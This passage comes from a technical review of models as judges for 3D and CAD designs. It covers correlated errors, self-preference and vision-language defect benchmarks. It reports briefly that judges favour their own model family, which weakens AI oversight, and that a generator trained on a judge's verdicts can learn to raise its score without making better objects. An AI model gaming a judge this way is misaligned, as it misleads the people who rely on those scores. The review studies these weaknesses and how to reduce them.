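Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure called CAPA. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are right, so CAPA removes the agreement expected from their accuracy:

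CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so they would agree on about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is 0.42. A value of 0 means no more agreement than independent models would show, and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

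Nine models then judged whether written answers by 39 models were correct, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% against 41%. The effect was usually weaker for larger judges but never disappeared.

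The researchers also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different companies. More capable models made more similar mistakes. This is a correlation, and the researchers couldn't make a model less similar to the others without changing its ability, so the cause is unclear.

More recent models show the same pattern when they act as judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the correlation between models' errors when choosing the better of two answers, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. Leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The average among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was 0.56. The average between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07.

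A second judge can still help at a correlation of 0.56. GPT, Claude and Grok were each wrong about 8% of the time on that test. When one of them was wrong, another would also be wrong in about 60% of cases, far above the 8% expected if their errors were independent. In the other 40%, the second judge would be right.

Low correlation alone is also not enough. Hossain and colleagues added five small open judges, with an average accuracy of 66%, to six leading ones. The majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second dataset, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

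### Agreement among models that work separately

Liu, however, found that agreement across models can verify solutions better than a single model. In the main experiment, Qwen3-235B produced 12 solutions to each problem. Three models from other families solved each problem without seeing those solutions, and the system picked the Qwen3-235B solution whose answer had the most support among the three models. The table compares this method with two that use only Qwen3-235B.

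| Test | Model scores its own solutions | Most common of its own answers | Most support from other models | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 mathematics problems) | 30.0% | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench (674 problems) | 62.2% | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GPQA (198 science questions) | 26.3% | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems) | 95.9% | 96.7% | 97.2% | 97.9% |

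The consensus method did better on every test, and the results were similar when DeepSeek-V3.2 produced the solutions. But the consensus method changed the procedure as well as the models. The other models solved each problem from scratch, while the single model scored finished solutions, so the comparison doesn't show that an outside model would have scored those solutions better.

The other models may also have been better at the problems. Liu tested this by comparing groups of different models with repeated answers from one model, at equal average accuracy. The mixed groups were 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate on AIME 2024, but this advantage nearly vanished on AIME 2025 and GPQA. The controlled evidence that using different models helps much by itself therefore comes only from the 30 problems in AIME 2024.

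The experiment does help to separate weights from family. The average correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for Qwen models of different sizes and 0.47 for models from different families. About three quarters of the drop thus came from changing the model within a family. Liu's formula shows what these correlations imply. For three models with average accuracy *a* and error correlation *ρ*,

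share of problems all three get wrong = (1 − *a*) × ((1 − *a*)*k* + 1)/(*k* + 1) × ((1 − *a*)*k* + 2)/(*k* + 2), where *k* = 1/*ρ* − 1

If each model is right 80% of the time, the results are as follows.

| Group of three | Error correlation | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One model, three attempts | 0.68 | 12.6% |
| Same family | 0.52 | 9.2% |
| Different families | 0.47 | 8.2% |
| Fully independent models | 0 | 0.8% |

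Using different families helps a little, but it comes nowhere near independence.

Comparing models' answers exposes a mistake when their wrong answers differ, but not when they all give the same wrong answer. On GPQA, all four models gave the same wrong answer to four questions, not counting two that the grading program had marked incorrectly. Each case involved a shared convention or assumption. In a problem about a particle accelerator, for instance, they all answered 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. Comparing answers would also miss a wrong bolt clearance that several models had learned.

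Other studies found little benefit from consensus. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate. On one dataset, the majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On two others, the best model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli and Hossain and colleagues both use a standard formula to express the overlap as a number of independent votes:

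effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found much the same with 15 models. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

These results are compatible with Liu's because Kohli compared the panel with its best member, while Liu mainly compared it with the generator. Liu also reports that consensus doesn't beat the strongest member when the panel is very unequal. The number of possible answers matters too. Wrong answers to an open mathematics problem can all differ, but wrong answers to a question with only a few options often coincide. If judges can only pass or fail a flange, all the judges that are wrong about it give the same answer.

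A CAD system could get closer to Liu's method by having several models build the flange from the prompt and comparing the solids' measurements. If one model makes the bolt holes 6.0 mm wide and two make them 6.6 mm, the hole width needs checking. Liu ran short programs from four models on the same inputs. When all four models' programs behaved alike, 95.2% passed the hidden tests, compared with 52.9% when they didn't. For CAD, the comparison would have to allow for prompts that several different designs satisfy.

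### Opus judging Sonnet

The evidence suggests that using Opus as the judge is better for CADSmith than having Sonnet judge its own work. In Liu's experiment, most of the drop in shared errors came from switching to another model in the same family, and Zhou and colleagues found that strong judges help weaker generators most.

Sharing a model family with the generator probably still makes a judge less useful. In Lu and colleagues' study, judges produced smaller gains on average within their own family than outside it. That average includes small models judging large ones, so it may understate how much a stronger judge from the same family helps. But stronger judges also accepted more of their own family's wrong answers.

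Kim and colleagues examined a similar case by using a judge model's own answers as the answer key. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also found that judges from all four model families tested favoured models from their own family.

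A model from another company that is as strong as Opus would therefore probably accept somewhat fewer of Sonnet's errors. The improvement may be small, since Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies share about as many errors as models from the same company. A much weaker model from another company would be a poor replacement for Opus. None of these studies used renders, so they don't show whether a model from another company would also be better at finding faults in a part.

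### When the generator is already the strongest model

A designer who generates with the strongest model available cannot use a stronger one as the judge. The judge can then be the same model in a fresh context, a model of similar strength from another family, or a weaker model.

Lu and colleagues advise against using strong reasoning models to judge their own output, because these models gained little from it. Their results favour a similarly strong model from another family. Song's comparison of Opus and GPT-5.4 is consistent with a modest benefit from this, but doesn't establish one. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that a strong generator's remaining errors are hard for any judge to find.

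A weaker, separate model can still help if it rejects wrong parts more often than correct ones. Suppose the generator gets 90 out of 100 flanges right. The invented figures below compare a lenient self-check with a weaker but more independent judge.

| Judge | Correct flanges accepted (of 90) | Wrong flanges accepted (of 10) | Accepted flanges that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator in a fresh context | 88 | 9 | 91% |
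| A weaker outsider | 63 | 4 | 94% |

The outside judge produces the better result but sends back 27 good flanges, and revision could spoil some of them. Kim and colleagues found that judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, which suggests that this risk is realistic. The weaker judge can also happen to have knowledge the stronger one lacks, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in Gozel's experiment with number ranges.

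A weaker judge is safer for finding specific problems than for deciding when to stop. If it outputs that the bolt circle measures 56 mm, the geometry kernel can check that measurement before the generator changes anything.

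## How well do vision-language models judge 3D shape?

Most of the evidence on self-preference and outside judges comes from text and code, which a model receives in full, but a judge of 3D designs usually works from pictures. If the pictures hide a fault, or the judge can't detect it, a bad design can pass no matter which model made it.

### From a solid to a few pictures

*3D-DefectBench* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical way to prepare an object for a VLM. Software centres the object and scales it to a standard size. It then renders four views from the sides, one from above and one from below, each 512 pixels wide, and combines all six into a single image. The VLM's vision encoder converts this image into numbers, patch by patch, and passes them to the language model, which writes the judgement.

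Each step loses information. Scaling removes the part's true size. Six exterior views can't show a sealed cavity and show little of the inside of a deep, narrow hole. At this resolution, a 0.6 mm error in a bolt hole is only three or four pixels wide.

Lighting can also hide shape. Zhao and colleagues light their objects equally from all sides, which suits the painted game models they study. A plain grey CAD part would look like a flat silhouette under the same light. Barkley and colleagues instead shade surfaces lighter or darker depending on their angle to the light.

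Some systems add a normal map, whose colours show which way each surface faces, or a depth map, in which nearer surfaces are lighter. A depth map doesn't necessarily restore the missing scale. 3D-DefectBench adjusts the greys separately for each view, so they show which surface is nearer but not by how many millimetres.

### The GPT-4V evaluator

*GPT-4V(ision) is a Human-Aligned Evaluator for Text-to-3D Generation* (Wu, Yang et al., 2024) is an influential early test of VLMs as 3D judges. It used GPT-4V, an early VLM from OpenAI, to rank programs that make 3D objects from text. For each prompt, GPT-4V received renders of two programs' objects from four or nine viewpoints, along with matching normal maps. It picked the better object on a given criterion and explained its choice. Because its answers varied, the researchers repeated each comparison with different layouts, numbers of views and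 random seeds, then combined the results into Elo ratings.

They compared the resulting rankings with human experts' rankings using Kendall's tau. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so identical rankings score 1.

| Criterion | GPT-4V | Best earlier automatic score |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the prompt | 0.821 | 0.813 |
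| Plausible shape | 0.641 | 0.484 |
| Fit between texture and geometry | 0.564 | 0.581 |
| Texture detail | 0.821 | 0.813 |
| Geometry detail | about 0.79 | 0.744 |

GPT-4V's advantage was clearest on plausible shape, where it ordered about 82% of the pairs of programs the same way the experts did. On prompt match and texture detail, it barely beat the best earlier scoring method. But it came first or second on every criterion, and no earlier method did well on all of them.

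These figures describe rankings of whole programs, so they don't show how reliable GPT-4V would be on one object.

### Rating one object at a time

*DB-3DME* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs on single objects. People rated 2,619 generated meshes from Roblox, a games company, on a scale of 1 to 3 for geometry and for how well each mesh matched its prompt. VLMs then rated the same meshes from a grid of 24 views. The table gives the correlation between the VLM and human ratings.

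| Judge | Geometry | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.370 | 0.454 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.269 | 0.459 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.256 | 0.427 |
| GPT-4o | 0.260 | 0.414 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.176 | 0.232 |
| CLIP | 0.074 | 0.228 |

Every model was worse at judging geometry than at judging how well a design matched the prompt. Neither more reasoning nor asking for a justification helped much. Jia and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is perceiving the image rather than reasoning about it.

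The models also did poorly at matching the exact human ratings. On the test set, Gemini gave the same geometry rating as the human label for 43% of the meshes. One version of Qwen did so for 46%, although its ratings had almost no correlation with the human ones. It was within one point of the human rating 99.6% of the time, which suggests it rated nearly everything 2.

### Nine yes-or-no faults

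A rating of 2 out of 3 doesn't show what needs fixing, so Zhao and colleagues, most of them also at Roblox, built 3D-DefectBench around specific defects. They released it in July 2026 and revised it in October. For each of 1,006 objects, a judge decides whether each of nine defects is present. Five concern geometry: missing parts, wrong pose or placement, fused or incomplete parts, extra geometry, and poor form or surface. The other four are texture defects, such as blur or shadows painted onto the surface.

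The objects came from two versions of Roblox's own generator, so none of the VLMs judged its own output. Five trained annotators labelled each object, and the majority vote set the label. Two expert 3D artists, who had written the defect definitions, also labelled 129 objects. The annotators and artists could rotate the mesh and zoom in, while the VLMs saw only still pictures.

Most objects lack most of the geometry defects, so a judge that never reports a fault can be right most of the time. The researchers therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts no better than chance:

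MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

Here *TP* is the number of faulty objects the judge flags, *FN* the number it misses, *FP* the number of good objects it flags and *TN* the number it passes. Suppose 10 of 100 flanges lack a bolt hole.

| Judge | Faulty flanges flagged (of 10) | Good flanges flagged (of 90) | Correct verdicts | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
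| Never reports a fault | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Weak | 4 | 6 | 88% | 0.33 |
| Good | 8 | 2 | 96% | 0.78 |

The weak judge makes more mistakes than the judge that never reports a fault, but its verdicts contain some information. It still accepts six of the ten bad flanges. (The formula gives zero divided by zero for the first judge, which by convention counts as 0.)

The next table gives the average MCC over the defects of each kind for eight of the 12 models in the main comparison. The expert columns include only verdicts that both artists agreed on. The last column covers 506 objects that the researchers did not use when choosing how to present the pictures.

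| Judge | Geometry, experts | Texture, experts | Geometry, annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.298 | 0.386 | 0.206 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.282 | 0.280 | 0.185 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.253 | 0.406 | 0.204 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.217 | 0.218 | 0.226 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.180 | 0.301 | 0.193 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 0.226 | 0.125 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.017 | 0.078 | 0.027 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.082 |

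Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead on geometry is uncertain. Its score has a standard error of 0.047, and in an appendix to the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads by 0.247 to 0.229 on the same kind of test.

The researchers later added GPT-6 Astra, which scored 0.301 on geometry, measured against the annotators' labels for all 1,006 objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.215 on the same labels, so Astra was clearly better at geometry. Gemini's other geometry score, 0.298, was not measured on these labels and isn't comparable with Astra's. The two models tied on texture, at 0.169 and 0.168.

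### Which judge and which pictures

Zhao and colleagues tested eight models with 84 set-ups to find out what affects a judge's accuracy. The set-ups combined three camera arrangements, seven kinds of picture and four prompts, which ranged from one-sentence definitions to a detailed guide with examples. The experiment took about 1.2 million calls to the models.

The choice of model mattered most. For geometry, the best and worst models differed by 0.169 in average MCC. The best and worst kinds of picture differed by 0.022, camera arrangements by 0.019 and prompts by 0.009. Some changes helped one model but hurt another, so no setup was best for all models.

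Six colour views did as well as 14, and adding depth or normal maps didn't consistently help. Removing colour made the judges agree less with people, but the people had seen the objects in colour, so this doesn't prove that colour is necessary for seeing shape. When the researchers repeated the test on objects from another generator, TRELLIS, the six-view colour set-up with the detailed checklist again ranked first for geometry but fell to 20th of 84 for texture.

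The result about views has limits for CAD, because the VLM received all the pictures as one grid and had no way to get a closer look. Zhao and colleagues suggest that separate images, video or several turns of inspection might work better. So the result isn't evidence against the close-ups of joints that Barkley and colleagues suggested.

Claude Opus beat Claude Sonnet on both sets of geometry labels, which fits CADSmith's use of a stronger model as judge. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap model, scored higher than Opus on both sets. A model's general ability is therefore a poor guide to how well it detects faults in a shape. The comparison also supports LL3M's use of Gemini to inspect Claude's designs.

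### What the judges miss

The next table shows averages across all 12 models. "Found" is the share of real defects that the judges reported, and "correct" is the share of their reports that matched the human labels.

| Defect | Found, experts | Correct, experts | Found, annotators | Correct, annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parts | 42% | 32% | 35% | 14% |
| Fused or incomplete parts | 39% | 27% | 27% | 39% |
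| Extra geometry | 42% | 29% | 26% | 35% |
| Poor form or surface | 53% | 67% | 50% | 31% |
| Misplaced or overlapping texture | 25% | 86% | 19% | 56% |

The judges over-reported missing parts, and about six in seven of those reports were wrong by the annotators' labels. They under-reported misplaced texture, missing at least three quarters of the cases, though they were usually right when they did report it. Whether they over-reported or under-reported fused parts, extra geometry and poor surfaces depended on whose labels the researchers used. Wrong pose or placement, which the table leaves out, was too rare for reliable figures.

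Missed defects are the greater concern for a refinement loop, especially in the category "fused or incomplete parts". This category includes detached pieces, holes and gaps, like the loose arms of CADSmith's drone frame. The average judge missed 61% of these defects when measured against the experts' labels and 73% when measured against the annotators'. The strongest judges miss fewer, since the average includes models that detect hardly any defects.

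The judges were only slightly better at finding serious defects. They found 42% of the geometry defects that annotators had marked as major, compared with 32% of all geometry defects. The paper describes major defects as "almost always caught", but its own averages don't support that.

The judges used the pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.298 on geometry with the pictures and the object's prompt, 0.248 with the pictures alone and 0.096 with the text alone.

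### How well people agree

Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the labels. Agreement between the two artists, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.38 to 0.57 for geometry defects and from 0.28 to 0.36 for texture. The annotators agreed even less with one another. Between the artists and the annotators, kappa on the same 129 objects was 0.44 for geometry and 0.16 for texture.

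Labelling errors lower even a perfect judge's score. Suppose the people labelling the 100 flanges mark seven of the ten faulty ones and three good ones as faulty. A judge that identifies exactly the ten faulty flanges would get an MCC of 0.67.

Using only the verdicts both artists agree on removes some of this noise, but it also removes the hard cases, which a refinement loop still has to handle. The artists disagreed on 16% of the geometry verdicts and 34% of the texture verdicts.

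A fairer test compares VLMs with another trained person. Zhao and colleagues scored one artist against the other, and one annotator against the majority of the remaining four, then scored the VLMs against the same labels.

| Labels | Person, geometry | Best VLM, geometry | Person, texture | Best VLM, texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 0.519 | 0.403 | 0.312 | 0.206 |
| Four annotators | 0.316 | 0.259 | 0.289 | 0.219 |

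The best VLM trails the person in every comparison, although the best model differs between columns. The gap is smaller than it might seem from a score of 0.298 out of 1. The strongest VLMs also did better on geometry than about 70% of the individual annotators, measured against the labels on which the experts agreed. The comparisons don't include GPT-6 Astra, which may have narrowed the gap.

Weak labels also affect which judge looks best. The ranking of the 12 models based on the experts' labels correlated with the ranking based on the annotators' labels at 0.84 for geometry but 0.67 for texture.

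### Training a generator on a judge's verdicts

*Judging to Improve* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, June 2026) used a VLM's verdicts to improve the generator itself. It trained TRELLIS, which turns a photo into a 3D object, to make furniture that a judge would prefer.

A generator trained this way can learn to get higher scores from the judge without making better furniture. The researchers therefore used one VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to choose the training examples and another, InternVL3-8B, to score the results. A refinement loop also needs its critic and scorer to be separate models, which they were not in Procedura.

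The judging procedure had three problems during development. One was that Qwen, when shown seven images at once, chose between the two objects by their position, so its verdict changed every time they were swapped. Showing one image per object fixed this.

The second problem came from the renders. TRELLIS can display an object as Gaussian splats, a cloud of soft coloured blobs, which made broken meshes look whole. The judge split its choices almost evenly between meshes, even when one had an obvious defect. The researchers switched to normal maps of the mesh from four sides, where holes and missing parts stood out. Zhao and colleagues found that normal maps add little, but they rendered the mesh directly in both cases, so the benefit here may come mostly from replacing the splats.

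Without seeing the original photo, a judge could prefer a clean object of the wrong shape to a rougher one of the right shape. The researchers only partly solved this by using more complete views and checking that the judge could recognise large differences in quality, since a much neater object can still have the wrong shape. This is another reason to give a CAD judge the original prompt.

Asaria and colleagues also interpret order flips as a measure of how close two objects are in quality. When both objects came from the same untrained TRELLIS, 94% of Qwen's verdicts flipped, compared with about 26% in their companion study, where the objects came from different generators. A flip during refinement might therefore mean that two versions are too similar in quality to rank. But a judge can also fail to separate two objects because the pictures hide a real difference, as with the splats.

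The researchers paired normal outputs with deliberately poor ones to get clear preferences for training. They tried six training methods on clean photos and on photos they had cropped, blurred and partly covered. Only one method, which repaired the encoded photo before TRELLIS used it, won any valid comparisons with the original generator. The control column shows how often the evaluation judge preferred an object made from a clean photo to one made from a damaged photo.

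| Damage to the photo | Wins for the adapted version | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 12.5% | 100% |
| Medium | 25% | 50% |
| Severe | 50% | 83% |

The best result, four wins out of eight, matched the original but missed the 65% target. Each figure comes from only eight objects, so that result is consistent with a true rate from about 16% to 84%. The medium-damage control also suggests that the judge couldn't reliably see the difference at that level of damage. No people rated the furniture.

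Most of the training methods barely changed the objects, so even perfect verdicts from a judge might not have helped. The result therefore doesn't show that a judge's verdicts are useless for improving objects. A refinement loop that edits code can make much larger changes.

### Training a model to judge

Another approach is to train a VLM specifically to judge shape. *Gen3DEval* (Maiti, Agapito and Kokkinos, 2025) trained a model with about 8 billion parameters to pick the better of two objects. It used renders of 140,000 meshes made by artists, more than 5,000 human comparisons of objects from 13 generators, and pairs with one deliberately damaged object, for example with parts of its surface deleted or floating pieces added. The table gives the share of pairs on which each model picked the better object.

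| Test | Gen3DEval | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance, familiar generators | 90% | 59% |
| Appearance, unfamiliar generators | 89% | 69% |
| Surface, deliberate damage | 99% | 54% |
| Surface, unfamiliar generators | 67% | 54% |
| Match with the prompt, unfamiliar generators | 86% | 55% |

Gen3DEval learned to recognise the kinds of surface damage its makers had added, but its reliability dropped from 99% to 67% on surfaces from generators it hadn't seen. Other judges trained on artificial faults can have the same problem. Maiti and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of varied, human-labelled surface comparisons. They also report erratic verdicts on objects with the Janus fault, such as an animal with a second face on the back of its head.

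Jia and colleagues also improved a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by training it on their human ratings. It then matched people's geometry ratings exactly 62% of the time, up from 44%. Its correlation with those ratings rose to 0.594, compared with 0.346 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same test set. All the meshes came from one company's generation system, so the judge may do better or worse on meshes from other systems.

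Further tests suggest why training helps. Adapting only the vision encoder gave a correlation of 0.594, compared with 0.519 for adapting only the language model. In a separate experiment with neither adapted, a simple scoring formula applied directly to the encoder's output reached 0.471, but the correlation fell to 0.337 when the same information first passed through the language model. Three other small Qwen models showed the same kind of drop. The encoder had apparently picked up details of the shape that were harder to recover after the language model had processed them.

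This fits the finding that extra reasoning didn't help GPT-5 judge geometry. It also suggests that a stronger judge may need better vision more than better reasoning. However, none of the four models tested is close to the most capable models available.

### Tests on CAD parts

Game objects and furniture have recognisable shapes, so a viewer can often tell that a chair lacks a leg. Mechanical parts are harder to judge because they are plain and often symmetrical, and two parts may differ only in a hole or a rounded edge. *Blueprint2CAD* (Valverde, Xie-Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November. It gave a line drawing and a render to six VLMs, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, and asked whether both images showed the same part.

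The models judged 52% to 67% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, since half of the pairs matched. Each model was biased toward answering "yes" or "no", and asking it to reason step by step changed the bias but did not remove it. In a refinement loop, a judge biased toward "yes" would be lenient with every generator.

The models did especially badly when the drawing showed the front of a part and the render showed the top or bottom. Some of these pairs would be hard for anyone. The flange, for example, looks like little more than a rectangle from the front but a disc with seven holes from above. A judge in a CAD loop normally gets several views, so its task is easier.

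In the same study, Valverde and colleagues used vision encoders to find the render that matched a drawing among 10,000 parts, and viewpoint made a large difference. When the program compared views from the same direction, the best encoder ranked the right part first 65% of the time. Without knowing the directions, the best result was 43%, lower than the 49% that a simple comparison of outlines reached with known directions. If a user supplies a drawing, a CAD loop can take advantage of this by rendering the part from the same directions.

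More views helped mainly when they came from a new axis. One encoder found 15% of the parts from the front view alone, 16% with the back view added, and 42% with the view from below added as well. A judge looking for faults still needs opposite views, since a pocket cut into the back of a part is invisible from the front.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-VL 8B on matching and non-matching pairs. Its accuracy rose by a few points, but it became more biased toward one answer and still failed when the viewpoints differed. The training run was small, so a larger one might do better.

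*End-to-End Autonomous Generation of Human Assembly Plans* (October 2026) also cites earlier work reporting that VLMs get worse at spatial tasks that involve rotation, a change of perspective or hidden surfaces, and that they struggle to recognise technical components in CAD images.

A wrong verdict on a CAD part can come from misreading the picture or from misunderstanding the design. *BenchCAD* (2026) distinguishes these causes by asking the same questions about a part's renders and about its CadQuery code. If a model counts six holes correctly from the code but not from the renders, it misread the picture. CADSmith's judge receives both the renders and the code, so a correct verdict doesn't show that it understood the picture.

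Counting holes also requires a definition of a hole. The flange has six holes if only the bolt holes count, and seven if the centre hole counts too. *A Real-World CAD Segmentation Benchmark* (2026) found such cases ambiguous even for people, and its annotators marked only cavities relevant to placing fasteners. Barkley and colleagues' instruction to count "holes/bolts/mounting points" can cause the same confusion. Asking for the number of 6.6 mm holes on the bolt circle would be clearer.

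Small gaps and overlaps are even harder to judge. *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2026), a case study of GPT-6 Astra, includes a car's suspension arm that the model rebuilt from three pictures. The result has the main features, including the forked arms and both bushings (the sleeves at the pivots). But it consists of three separate solids instead of one, and the bushings overlap the body by about 0.45 and 135 cubic millimetres. The smaller overlap equals a cube less than 0.8 mm wide. The part's longest side measures 316 mm instead of 489 mm, an error that would not show in rescaled renders.

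A validity check would pass these solids, as with CADSmith's drone frame, but counting them, computing their intersections and measuring the whole part expose all three faults.

Some CAD benchmarks already avoid asking the VLM such questions. *RealCADBench* tells the VLM judging individual parts to ignore contact, collisions and overall scale, and checks the mesh's integrity with a program. *MUSE* (2026), which tests multi-component designs, measures connections and clearances on the solid and uses a VLM only to judge whether the design suits its function. To check the VLM's judgments, four people rated 20 designs in two rounds. Even perfect agreement with them would have shown only that the VLM could assess function from renders, and *MUSE* warns that a VLM's assessment can't verify how a design would perform mechanically.
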